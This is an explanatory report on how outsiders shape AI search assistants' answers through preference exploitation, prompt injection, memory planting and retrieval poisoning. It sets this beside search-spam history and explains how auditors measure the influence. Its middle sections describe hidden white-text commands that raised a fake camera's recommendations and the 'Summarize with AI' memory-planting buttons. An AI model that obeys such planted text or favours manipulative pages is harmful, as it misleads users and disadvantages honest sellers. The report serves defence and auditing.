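# How outsiders shape what AI assistants say by exploiting the models' preferences for style and source

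## How a web page comes to shape an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini use a language model to answer people's questions, and for many questions they search the web first. The assistant fetches some pages and gives the model text from a few of them, and the model writes one answer, usually with links to its sources. The people who wrote those pages so have some influence over the answer. Businesses that depend on recommendations have noticed, and a growing trade advises them on what to publish and where. Some of the advice concerns the models' preferences. For example, a model may favor a page whose opening sentence repeats the question, or a newspaper's review over the manufacturer's own page. An outsider who learns these preferences can write to suit them, often without including a false statement or a hidden command.

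*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its vocabulary. It defines a *generative engine* as a system that combines a search engine with one or more language models. The system takes a user's question and any information it holds about the user, then writes a response based on the pages it found. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means changing content so that such an engine uses, cites or recommends it more. *Search engine optimization* (SEO), the older practice, means changing pages or links so that a search engine ranks the pages higher in its results. An SEO consultant can look up a page's rank, but GEO has no single number like that because an answer may quote a page at length, link to it in passing, or repeat its claims without a link.

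### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "which camera should I buy?"

An engine can only find pages that its crawler, the program that collects pages for a search index, has already read. Site owners control the crawler's access. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a site becomes eligible to appear when its owner lets the company's search crawler in. Google requires that a page already be in its search index and qualify for a text preview there. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that lets owners take their sites out of its AI answers.

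Once the question arrives, the assistant either searches or answers from what the model learned in training. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also request a search. Shopping questions seem to trigger searches far more often than general ones. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 prompts from real users and found that ChatGPT searched on 18 of the 23 commercial prompts and 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks brands in AI answers. Rates also differ between question sets. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) cites an audit, mostly of Swiss queries, in which ChatGPT skipped the search 57.8% of the time. The camera question will probably lead to a search, but an outsider cannot force one or see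 whether one took place in a stranger's conversation.

The assistant then rewrites the question as search queries. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent each of 651 questions about US home internet service to ChatGPT and Gemini 13 times through their APIs (the interfaces that other software uses to call an engine). ChatGPT's API returned the search queries and the ranked list of pages along with the answer. ChatGPT turned each question into about four keyword queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user had not named to 28%. The camera question might therefore become one query for beginners' cameras of the year and another that names a famous manufacturer. The study used small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

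Personal details can also affect the search queries an assistant writes. ChatGPT may draw on saved memories and approximate location, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may lead it to search for vegan ones in that city. Google calls its own version of this rewriting *query fan-out*, and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn that produces separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. An outsider can guess at likely queries and write pages that answer them, but the actual queries are much harder to predict. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7%.

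*Retrieval*, the next step, fetches candidate pages for each query. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research system that reproduces the whole sequence, splits each page into passages and keeps those that score highest on BM25, a standard formula that rewards words shared with the query, especially rare ones. Commercial engines do not publish their methods. In the ChatGPT replay, a page's rank correlated weakly with its closeness in meaning to the queries (0.20) and even more weakly with the words it shared with them (0.08), so most of the ordering depended on signals that outsiders do not observe.

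A page's rank in ordinary search is a poor guide to whether an assistant will retrieve or cite it. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, as were 93% of the pages Gemini cited. Google tells site owners that SEO still matters for AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers in its search product, because both rely on its core ranking systems. Both can be true, because Chen and Koudas tested Gemini's API and not those search features, but an auditor should not assume that findings about one Google product apply to another.

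Whether ChatGPT cites a page depends heavily on retrieval. All 22,315 web addresses that it cited in the replay came from its own searches. Among pages of the same website, retrieval (how often ChatGPT fetched a page and how often it placed the page in the top five) explained 32% of the variation in citations over 90 days, while fourteen measured properties of the pages themselves, including length, headings and how well the title matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

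*Reranking* reorders the candidates and so determines which few the model will read. *SAGEO Arena* does this with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and one passage together and returns a relevance score. The outsider controls the passage but never sees the score. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first and 3.5% of those it had ranked 11th to 20th.

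The surviving text enters the *context*, which is everything the model is given when it writes an answer: the user's question, the operator's instructions, and whole web pages or short extracts. The order of the sources matters for some models. Chen and Koudas took eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied their order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% regardless of position. The camera maker who wrote one of those sources does not know which of its sentences reached the model or whose text appears beside them.

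Finally the model writes the answer and attaches citations, and its preferences for wording and source can change what it recommends. Citations show only part of what influenced the answer. In the home-internet answers, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named it either, which suggests that the model drew on its training. Outsiders can read the answers to questions they ask themselves, and they can count visitors who click through. Google also reports to site owners how often its AI answers linked to their site for a group of related searches. But outsiders can't see all the answers that other users received. A page that the search never finds won't be cited, however persuasive it is, because a page has to get through every step. Its chance of a citation is therefore the product of its chances at each step.

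### The attacker's position

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes an attacker who owns a web page, or a plugin (an external tool that the assistant can call), and wants the model to favor it over competitors. The attacker can write anything on the page but has no access to the model's internals or the search index, and must get the page into the top results by ordinary means. Nestaas and colleagues don't study how the page gets into the top results, only what happens once it is there.

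An outsider does not need to own a site to place text where a model will read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors alongside site owners among the people who can do this, and a contributor may be anyone with a forum account. A comment under an article on a respected site may even be more effective than a new page elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust the unvetted comments on it.

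This attacker can also practice by changing a sentence, asking the assistant again and comparing the answers, as often as they are willing to pay for. The ChatGPT replay shows that a paying customer can obtain the queries and ranked pages for their own questions, so the system is less opaque than its operators may think. The attacker can't see other people's conversations, but the operator can log the queries, candidates and context behind every answer.

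### Preference exploitation and its neighbors

*Preference exploitation* means influencing a model's answer by matching what the model favors, without giving it instructions. In an example from Nestaas and colleagues, a shop expects people to ask for the best and cheapest smartphone, so it publishes a page that claims to sell them. The model is likely to recommend the shop even if the claim is false. It is still doing what the user asked, but it has put too much weight on a page that echoes the question.

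OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party misleading the model by slipping malicious instructions into the conversation. Nestaas and colleagues made web pages for fictitious cameras and, on some of them, hid an instruction in tiny white type to recommend only that camera. Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended the fictitious cameras in 34.0% of trials without the hidden text and 59.4% with it. It recommended real cameras from established brands in 57.9%. The test questions pointed Copilot to the researchers' own site, so the pages did not have to compete with others to be retrieved. The results are for Copilot as it was in 2024.

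The two practices overlap. Nestaas and colleagues group both under the name "Preference Manipulation Attacks", and in some of their trials an attack needed only to greet the assistant by name and praise the product. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through persuasion and false pretexts. The distinction still matters to defenders because a filter that looks for commands will miss a page that manipulates the assistant without them.

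*Retrieval poisoning* means planting false documents in the collection that an assistant searches, so that it retrieves them for a chosen question. For example, a camera shop's assistant might answer from an internal help library. If someone with permission to upload files added a fake recall notice, the assistant could start telling customers that a safe camera is dangerous. The false content causes the wrong answer, and the model may have no unusual preference for style or source. On the open web, a page can combine a false claim with wording that the model favors.

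Advertisers can pay for a place beside an assistant's answer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in five more countries, including Brazil and Japan, by August. An illustration in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows tips for a potluck dinner above an ad for a grocer's enchilada kit, which is labeled as sponsored. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers. Readers can see from the label that the grocer paid, but if a seller gets the kit into the tips themselves by exploiting the model's preferences, it looks like ordinary advice.

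Search companies already treat some of this as cheating. "Black-hat" SEO, which breaks a search engine's rules, includes stuffing pages with keywords and building networks of sites that link to one another. Google's spam rules now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search product, though people disagree about where fair optimization ends.

### Who has a motive, and who is harmed

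Ordinary businesses are the best-documented group. Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 real companies to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies used a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. This is prompt injection, and its success varied between assistants and over time, but the companies' motive is the same as in preference exploitation. ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a search, so a planted memory could also affect later searches on other subjects.

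Marketing agencies and toolmakers profit by selling the methods. Microsoft traced the buttons to free, ready-made software whose promoters called it an SEO "growth hack". Nestaas and colleagues include propagandists in their threat model, as attackers who want a particular piece of misinformation to reach the user. A fraudster could try to get an assistant to recommend a fake shop or a worthless investment. Microsoft found no scammers in its sample, although one company's prompt promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's.

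The person who asked about cameras may end up with a worse one, a small loss. Several of the prompts in Microsoft's sample promoted health and finance sites, where a biased answer can do much more harm. Honest competitors are also harmed, because an answer has room for only a few recommendations. The operator's reputation suffers if users learn that outsiders could manipulate the advice.

### The order of work for a defender

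An operator should measure before changing anything. The first step is to find out how much answers vary without interference. In the ChatGPT replay, two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages, so one odd answer is not evidence of interference. Next, the operator should run controlled tests of the model's preferences, changing a page's wording or its publisher's name while keeping everything else fixed, to see whether the recommendation changes. The operator can then search the live assistant's logs for pages that have gained influence through the features that mattered in those tests. Defenses come last because they produce false positives. A filter that demotes pages for echoing the user's question, for example, will also demote honest pages that simply answer it. The operator needs the earlier measurements to judge whether the protection is worth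 those errors.

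## What search engines learned from fighting spam

Search engines have had to deal with errors of this kind since the 1990s. Whenever an engine came to rely on a new signal for ranking pages, some site owners learned to fake it, and the engine's response often hurt honest sites along with the spammers. In *Adversarial Web Search*, Castillo and Davison (2011) trace the motive to the fact that people click only the top few results, so a page further down gets few visitors. They cite an estimate that in 2005 a spammer could expect about $6 for each sale of Viagra and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. So few visitors bought anything that a spammer needed millions of page views to stay profitable.

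### From words to links

Early search engines relied heavily on matching the words in a query to the words on a page, which the page's author controls completely. Spammers repeated popular search terms thousands of times, often in invisible text, a practice known as *keyword stuffing*. They also abused metadata, the labels that describe a page but aren't shown to readers. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, report that metadata had largely failed as an aid to search because of this abuse. Sites that labeled their pages accurately got little benefit from it.

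Brin and Page built Google around a signal that a page's author does not control so easily, the links from other people's pages. Their formula, PageRank, treats a link as a vote. A vote from an important page counts for more, and a page divides its vote equally among all the pages it links to:

PageRank of page p = 0.85 × (the sum, over every page q that links to p, of q's PageRank ÷ the number of links on q) + 0.15 ÷ N

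Brin and Page explain PageRank with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page's score is the probability of finding the surfer there. With the usual setting, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time. If a page with a score of 0.002 has ten links, each linked page receives 0.85 × 0.002 / 10, or 0.00017, from it.

The last term, 0.15 ÷ N, is a small allowance that every page receives, even a worthless one. Spammers collected these allowances with *link farms*, large groups of bogus pages that all link to one target. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 got there through link manipulation. Links had been a better signal than words because they were harder to get, but they lost that advantage once spammers could produce them by the thousand.

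Search engines then had to find link farms without punishing sites that linked to each other for good reasons. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, admit that the two are hard to tell apart. Local clubs that recommend one another can look much like a small link farm.

### Trust that starts from vetted sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed giving the allowance only to a few sites that a person had checked, called *seeds*. Their method, TrustRank, is otherwise the same as PageRank. Each site splits its trust among the sites it links to, and 15% is lost at every step, so a site many links away from the seeds receives little. A farm that no trusted site links to has no trust to pass on, however many pages it contains. Brin and Page had suggested in 1998 that favoring a chosen group of pages could make the system almost impossible to mislead.

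The test used 31 million sites from the 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine. Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for sites whose links led, directly or in several steps, to many others, and discarded any that were not listed in a major web directory. From the 1,250 best candidates they chose 178 seeds by hand, accepting only sites controlled by an identifiable organization, such as a university or a government body. They then sorted all the sites into 20 groups by score, from highest to lowest, and judged a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank group was spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. One of the researchers judged the sites because they could not find an independent expert with enough time.

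Over 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links. Unless they were seeds, they received a trust score of zero regardless of quality. PageRank had already placed them at the bottom, so they lost little in practice, but a good new site still had to wait for a trusted site to link to it.

Spammers now needed links from respectable sites, which were harder to get than links from their own. Some posted links on unmoderated message boards. Others built "honey pots", pages of useful material such as copies of software documentation. These attracted honest links and secretly passed the benefit on to spam. The search companies agreed on a tag called *nofollow*, which a site can attach to a link so that it earns no credit. Comment spam continued even where the tag had made it pointless. Castillo and Davison conclude that a defense stops spammers only once they realize that it works.

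### Hidden pages, cheap articles and Google's penalties

*Cloaking* works because an engine ranks whatever its crawler receives. The spammer's server recognizes the crawler and sends it a respectable page, but sends human visitors something else. An engine can catch this by fetching the page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the results.

Search engines could remove a site from their index if they caught it spamming. In 2006 Google temporarily removed the German sites of BMW and Ricoh, so people searching Google for BMW could not find its official site. Castillo and Davison use the case to show that a site's quality does not determine whether it spams. They add that a famous company can get back into the index fairly quickly, while recovery is slow and difficult for most sites.

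*Content farms* were harder to deal with because their pages were real articles, written cheaply and in huge numbers to match popular searches. They had the right words without any hidden text. Google's Panda update, launched in 2011, demoted low-quality sites. In early 2012, Google also lowered sites that put little content near the top of the page, and it launched the Penguin update that April. Google (2012) described Penguin as a measure against sites that broke its quality guidelines. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012), it mainly hit sites with many low-quality incoming links.

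Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported that Panda affected about 12% of searches and Penguin about 3%. Neither figure separates deserved demotions from mistakes. Penguin also created a new risk for honest site owners, because a bad link that had once been useless might now do harm, and owners cannot fully control who links to them. Even Google had trouble describing the boundary between spam and legitimate SEO. It first used the term "over-optimization", then withdrew it because it blurred the difference.

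### Borrowed reputations

In March 2024 Google announced rules against three more practices. One rule forbids buying an expired domain name to exploit the previous site's reputation. Another forbids publishing pages in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Language models could produce text for almost nothing, so the amount of text on a site had become a poor sign of effort. The rule on bulk publishing depends on the publisher's purpose, so an honest site that automatically generates thousands of useful pages, such as a timetable service, relies on Google to judge its purpose correctly.

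The third rule concerns *site reputation abuse*, in which an established site publishes a third party's pages so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere. For example, a newspaper might let an outside company run a coupon section under its web address, so that the coupons benefit from the reputation its journalists earned. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google began enforcing the rule by hand in May 2024. As PPC Land (2024) described it in September, the rule still applied only to pages published with little oversight by the host.

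That exemption ended in November. After reviewing licensing deals, part-ownership agreements and other arrangements that gave the host some involvement, Google (2024) concluded that no amount of involvement made the content the host's own. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links (which earn the site a commission) remain acceptable unless the site is also trying to exploit its rankings. Separate Google systems treat a section that is very different from the rest of a site as its own site, so the section can lose traffic even if it hasn't broken any rule.

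Assistants that favor well-known publishers face the same problem. A page at a newspaper's web address may have been written by someone else, so an operator who wants to reward good publishers has to find out who produced each section of a site.

### Why secrecy buys only time

Google declined to say which signals Penguin used, to avoid helping people game it. Search engines have generally kept their methods secret and combined hundreds of signals. Spammers have responded by trying to fake every signal they suspect the engines use.

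Research on *competitive search* helps explain why hiding a ranking formula works less well over time. It treats ranking as a repeated game between publishers who want the top place for the same query. In the version that *CSP* (2025) simulates, each publisher starts with a document and rewrites it in every round. The engine then ranks the documents, and the publishers can see the ranking and their rivals' texts. Each ranking reveals something about the hidden formula. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), like most of this work, considers only "white-hat" changes, which do not make a document worse.

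*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes a theoretical result about games in which the ranking function is *single-peaked*, meaning that a document's score rises as it approaches some ideal and falls beyond it. For example, repeating a word may help up to a point and then hurt. Publishers who don't know where the peak lies can imitate the documents that ranked highest before. If they all do this, the game reaches a *minimax regret* equilibrium, in which each publisher minimizes its largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, without needing to learn the ranking formula.

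Language models can do the same job from very little evidence. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) entered bots based on GPT-4o in contests against students who did not know they were competing against software. The engine ranked short texts for 15 queries by a hidden measure of closeness in meaning. One bot saw only one pair of documents from each of the previous three rounds, with a note of which had ranked higher. On average it gained 9.8% of the largest possible change in rank per round, against 2.9% for the students. Its texts were relevant more often (80% against 64%), but human judges rated fewer of them as good quality (82% against 93%). A second bot, which saw complete rankings from two rounds, also climbed the rankings more than the students and wrote better texts.

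This kind of advantage tends to shrink as others catch up. In *RLRF* (2025), an agent trained on feedback from the ranking beat its untrained rivals, but by round 30 the rivals had narrowed the gap and the documents had grown more alike. When several trained agents competed, the ranked lists also became less varied.

Keeping the signals secret still helps somewhat because it makes each attempt more expensive. Castillo and Davison quote the view that an engine needs to catch only enough spam to make spamming a bad investment.

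### A thousand black-hat sites against AI search

In a large test, generative engines blocked nearly all of the old black-hat techniques, though partly for reasons unrelated to recognizing spam. For *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) assembled SEO-Bench, a collection of 1,000 real sites that had ranked on Google using keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection (sending visitors on to a malicious site) or *semantic confusion* (placing an illicit promotion inside otherwise legitimate text). Software did much of the sorting. The researchers checked 100 pages it had flagged for semantic confusion and found 23 false positives. They found 13 among 100 pages flagged for cloaking.

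Chen and colleagues took the queries for which these sites had ranked on Google and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source engines. They divided each engine's work into three phases and measured how much of what reached each phase failed to get through:

| Phase | Blocked, as a share of what reached it | Left from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | 15.7% | 843 |
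| Retrieval, including reranking | 98.2% | about 15 |
| Summarizing | 85.2% | about 2 |

About 0.22% of attempts survived all three phases (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148), so the engines blocked 99.78%. This calculation uses averages across engines, and some engines did worse. For Komo, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 1.6%, seven times the average, and 4.5% for the technique Komo handled worst.

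Much of the blocking in the first phase was accidental. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries. It refused 30.6% of those on safety grounds, but it treated the other 69.4% as statements that did not require a search, which would have blocked honest pages too.

Retrieval did most of the filtering, and query rewriting seems to be a large part of the reason. Black-hat pages often target an exact phrase, which the engines changed when they rewrote the query. When Chen and colleagues entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% failed to bring up the original site. However, they did not run the same test on honest pages. The replay by Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's retrieved pages hardly overlapped with Google's top 50, so an honest page that ranks well on Google would often disappear too. The 98.16% figure is therefore not a spam detection rate.

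The engines also tended to choose more prominent sites. ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference keeps out obscure spam but gives attackers a reason to plant comments or redirects on reputable sites. The models also avoided illicit material when summarizing. Illicit pages made up 10.98% of what the open-source engine Open-WebUI retrieved but only 0.23% of the references in its answers. This filtering would probably not exclude a camera maker's flattering page, since it contains nothing illicit.

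In the second part of the study, Chen and colleagues tested seven methods aimed at the new engines. They set up 450 blog sites that promoted different brands of the same type of product. They applied each method to 50 sites, left another 50 plain, and used semantic confusion on the remaining 50 for comparison. One method filled pages with the queries an engine was likely to write. The others added links between the sites, more images, an extra level of subheadings, shorter paragraphs, more product detail, or a question before each paragraph. The researchers asked each engine ten times for recommendations from the test domain only, and recorded which sites appeared.

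The table gives each group's share of the test sites an engine retrieved. With nine equal groups, a method that made no difference would get about 11%.

| Engine | Plain pages | Semantic confusion | Likely queries added | Shorter paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.3% | 0% | 19.8% | 28.1% |
| Komo | 8.3% | 0% | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| Open-WebUI | 9.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| Khoj | 12.4% | 3.5% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
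| Storm | 13.9% | 1.4% | 23.7% | 9.5% |
| Perplexica | 20.3% | 0% | 7.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 0% | 21.7% | 65.2% |

Pages with paragraphs cut to half their length got more than twice the share of plain pages on five of the seven engines, and pages with likely queries added did so on four. Semantic confusion, the most successful of the old techniques in the first part, did worse than plain pages on every engine except GPT Researcher, where both scored zero. No method worked on every engine. Extra subheadings did best on Khoj (26.7%), and plain pages beat every method except shorter paragraphs on Perplexica.

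These percentages are shares of the successes among test sites that competed only with one another, so they do not show how often a method would succeed against the rest of the web. Some results also rest on very small numbers. Perplexity's shares for the final answers are all multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on as few as eight appearances.

ChatGPT and Gemini are missing from the table because the models used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, refused to open the test pages. Both models date from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced them several times. An operator who wants to know how a current assistant treats black-hat sites would have to rerun SEO-Bench with a matched set of honest pages that also rank well on Google.

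## Measuring how much a page influences answers

Anyone who runs such a test first has to decide what counts as success for a page. Researchers use at least seven measures, and a page can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | How often the search fetches the page | The model may ignore a page it receives |
| Mention | How often the answer names the brand | The model may know the brand from training |
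| Citation | How often the answer links to the page | The page may not be where the claim came from |
| Share of the answer | How many of the words cite the page | Criticism counts as much as praise |
| Influence | What changes in the answer without the page | Another page may make the same claim |
| Faithfulness | Whether the page supports the claims that cite it | The page itself may be wrong |
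| Clicks | How many readers visit the page | Readers may take the advice without clicking |

Operators can see in their own logs which pages an engine retrieved, but outsiders often can't, even when the engine returns a list labeled as search results. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, examined such lists in July 2026 ("AEO", answer engine optimization, is another name for GEO). In all 77 responses from Perplexity's API, the "search results" were just the pages the answer cited. In captures of ChatGPT's consumer interface, only 5 of the 604 cited addresses appeared among the 1,481 listed results. ChatGPT's API, which Chen and Koudas used, reveals more about retrieval. Mehri and colleagues sell visibility measurements, but they also had to withdraw a study of their own because of this finding.

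A citation is weak evidence that the model used the page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined a model's internals and found that whether it attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage supplied the statement. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* that some claims rested on pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited.

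Audits of citation accuracy check whether the cited page supports the claim. Martinez reports that in a 2023 audit of four engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split 7,583 AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. In most of these cases the pages did not address the claim at all, though some of the missing support may have been behind paywalls or on social media sites that the researchers did not check. A citation can also be accurate when the claim is false, as when a camera maker's page falsely calls a camera waterproof and the answer repeats this with a link.

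Clicks are the measure closest to what a business wants, but they can fall while a page's influence on answers rises. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Share of the answer

Aggarwal and colleagues measured visibility by word count, meaning the share of an answer's words that are in sentences citing the source. If a sentence cites several sources, they split its words equally. A second version, *position-adjusted word count*, gives earlier sentences more weight:

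score of a source = (the sum, over every sentence that cites it, of the sentence's words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

In an answer of four equal sentences, a source cited in the first gets a weight of e^(−0.25), or about 0.78, where e is about 2.718. A source cited in the last gets e^(−1), or about 0.37. Each sentence has a quarter of the words, so multiplying the weights by 0.25 gives scores of about 0.19 and 0.09. Published results use scores rescaled to add up to 100% across all sources. If each sentence cites a different source, the first gets 35% and the last 17%. Because of the rescaling, a source can gain just because a rival lost words.

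Aggarwal and colleagues chose this curve because clicks on search results fall steeply with rank. Martinez objects that they did not test the curve on people reading AI answers. For product recommendations, it is usually better to record which products the answer lists and in what order.

### The chance of a citation

Martinez groups the steps that lead to a citation into three factors:

chance of citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that the search retrieves the page × chance that the answer cites the page once retrieved

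Suppose these are 0.42, 0.05 and 0.30. The page's chance is 0.42 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0063, or 0.63%. The first number comes from *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), the Swiss audit in which ChatGPT often skipped the search. The other two are made up for the example.

Now suppose the camera maker rewrites its page, and the last factor rises by 40%, from 0.30 to 0.42. An experiment that gives the page directly to the model would measure the full 40% gain. But if the new wording matches fewer searches and retrieval falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the page's chance becomes 0.42 × 0.04 × 0.42, or 0.71%, a total gain of only 12%. If retrieval fell below about 0.036, the rewrite would lower the page's chance. This is a real risk, since rewriting did reduce retrieval in *SAGEO Arena*.

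The first factor varies widely between models. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. With the other two factors unchanged, the page's chance would be 0.21% with the first model and 1.24% with the second. The operator's instructions also affect how often a model searches. When the researchers gave the older model o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. A site can therefore lose citations because an operator edited a prompt, even if the site itself hasn't changed.

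### How much answers vary on their own

Most studies of stability compare two lists of sources with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists of ten with five items in common score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

Schulte and colleagues asked four engines 32 German-language questions over about 45 days, from servers in Switzerland. The sources cited on consecutive days had an average Jaccard index of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. Repeated runs within 24 hours had an index of 0.32 to 0.43, so most of the apparent change from day to day was due to chance. Schulte and colleagues write that an index of 0.35 means 65% of the sources change, but this overstates the turnover, because two lists of equal length with that index share about half their sources.

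Small changes in wording add to the variation. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. The table uses data from December 2025 and shows *rank-biased overlap*, which runs from 0 to 1 like the Jaccard index but gives more weight to the top of the list.

| | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
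|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, two runs | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Before and after a cosmetic edit | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The more the edits changed an AI Overview's sources, the more its text tended to change (the correlation between source similarity and text similarity was 0.62).

Over longer periods, the sources change. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated 4,706 queries after about two months. The pages overlapped by 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary Google results, although the answers covered much the same topics. The researchers also repeated yes-or-no questions after five minutes and after a day. The answer changed in 9% to 28% of cases, even with the models' randomness set to zero where the engine allowed it. For example, an AI Overview's answer on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders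 Navarre changed from no to yes after five minutes. These engines used models from the GPT-4o period, but newer models also vary.

For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, running each prompt 50 times per engine and country. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. Answers differed even more between engines. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it.

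The number of runs needed depends on the question. Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt seven or eight times a day for two to four weeks. In the July data, eight runs were almost always enough to identify the item that most often came first when it led by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

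If runs are independent, the standard error of a citation rate p after n runs is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a source that appears in half of all answers, this is 0.18 after eight runs and 0.10 after 25. Rare citations are harder to measure. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a source that appears in none of three runs could still have a true rate as high as 63%. An auditor would need about 475 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the page from the earlier example at least once.

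Detecting its 12% gain directly would take roughly 180,000 answers for each version of the page (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). Measuring the factors separately takes far fewer samples. About 250 answers per version, all with the page in the context, would be enough to detect the change in the last factor, and about 6,700 searches per version would be enough to detect the loss of retrieval.

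### Removing one source

Citations and word counts show which pages an answer credits. An auditor can find out what a page changed by removing it and comparing the answers, which Martinez considers the proper test of influence. The operator takes a question and its saved context from the logs, then generates one set of answers with the page and another without it, keeping the instructions and all other pages the same.

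Suppose the camera is the first recommendation in 14 of 20 answers with the maker's page and 6 of 20 without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 68. The page almost certainly affects the recommendation, but 20 answers per condition are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Deleting a page also shortens the context and moves later sources up, which may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the page's content. Replacing the page with neutral text of the same length avoids this. The model's instructions also matter. *CITECHOICE* (2026) replays answers from saved copies of the sources and sensibly does not tell the model that it is comparing documents, but it does tell the model to use only those sources. An assistant that normally draws on its training may depend less on any one page, so an operator should replay the answers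 with the product's real instructions.

Removing a page and comparing the answers can miss the page's influence when other pages make the same claim. If a seller has posted the same praise on five sites, removing one post may change nothing, so the auditor has to remove all five together. A large effect does not prove manipulation, since a good review ought to influence the answer. To check whether a page exploits the model's preference for a style, the auditor can replace it with a plainly written version that contains the same facts. Any difference between the two answers is due to the presentation.

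### When a language model is the judge

Auditors usually have another language model grade the answers, since few can read thousands of them. This judge may share the preference under study, so a confident tone that sways the assistant may also sway the judge. Aggarwal and colleagues used a model to score qualities such as a citation's relevance, its influence and how likely a reader was to click on it. Martinez points out that the judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the answers.

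Martinez recommends choosing a judge from a different model family, hiding which version of the page produced each answer, and shuffling the answers. People should grade a sample for every quality that the judge scores. The auditor should then report how often the judge missed a real problem and how often it raised a false alarm. The auditor should also keep at least one measure that needs no judge, such as a count of citations.

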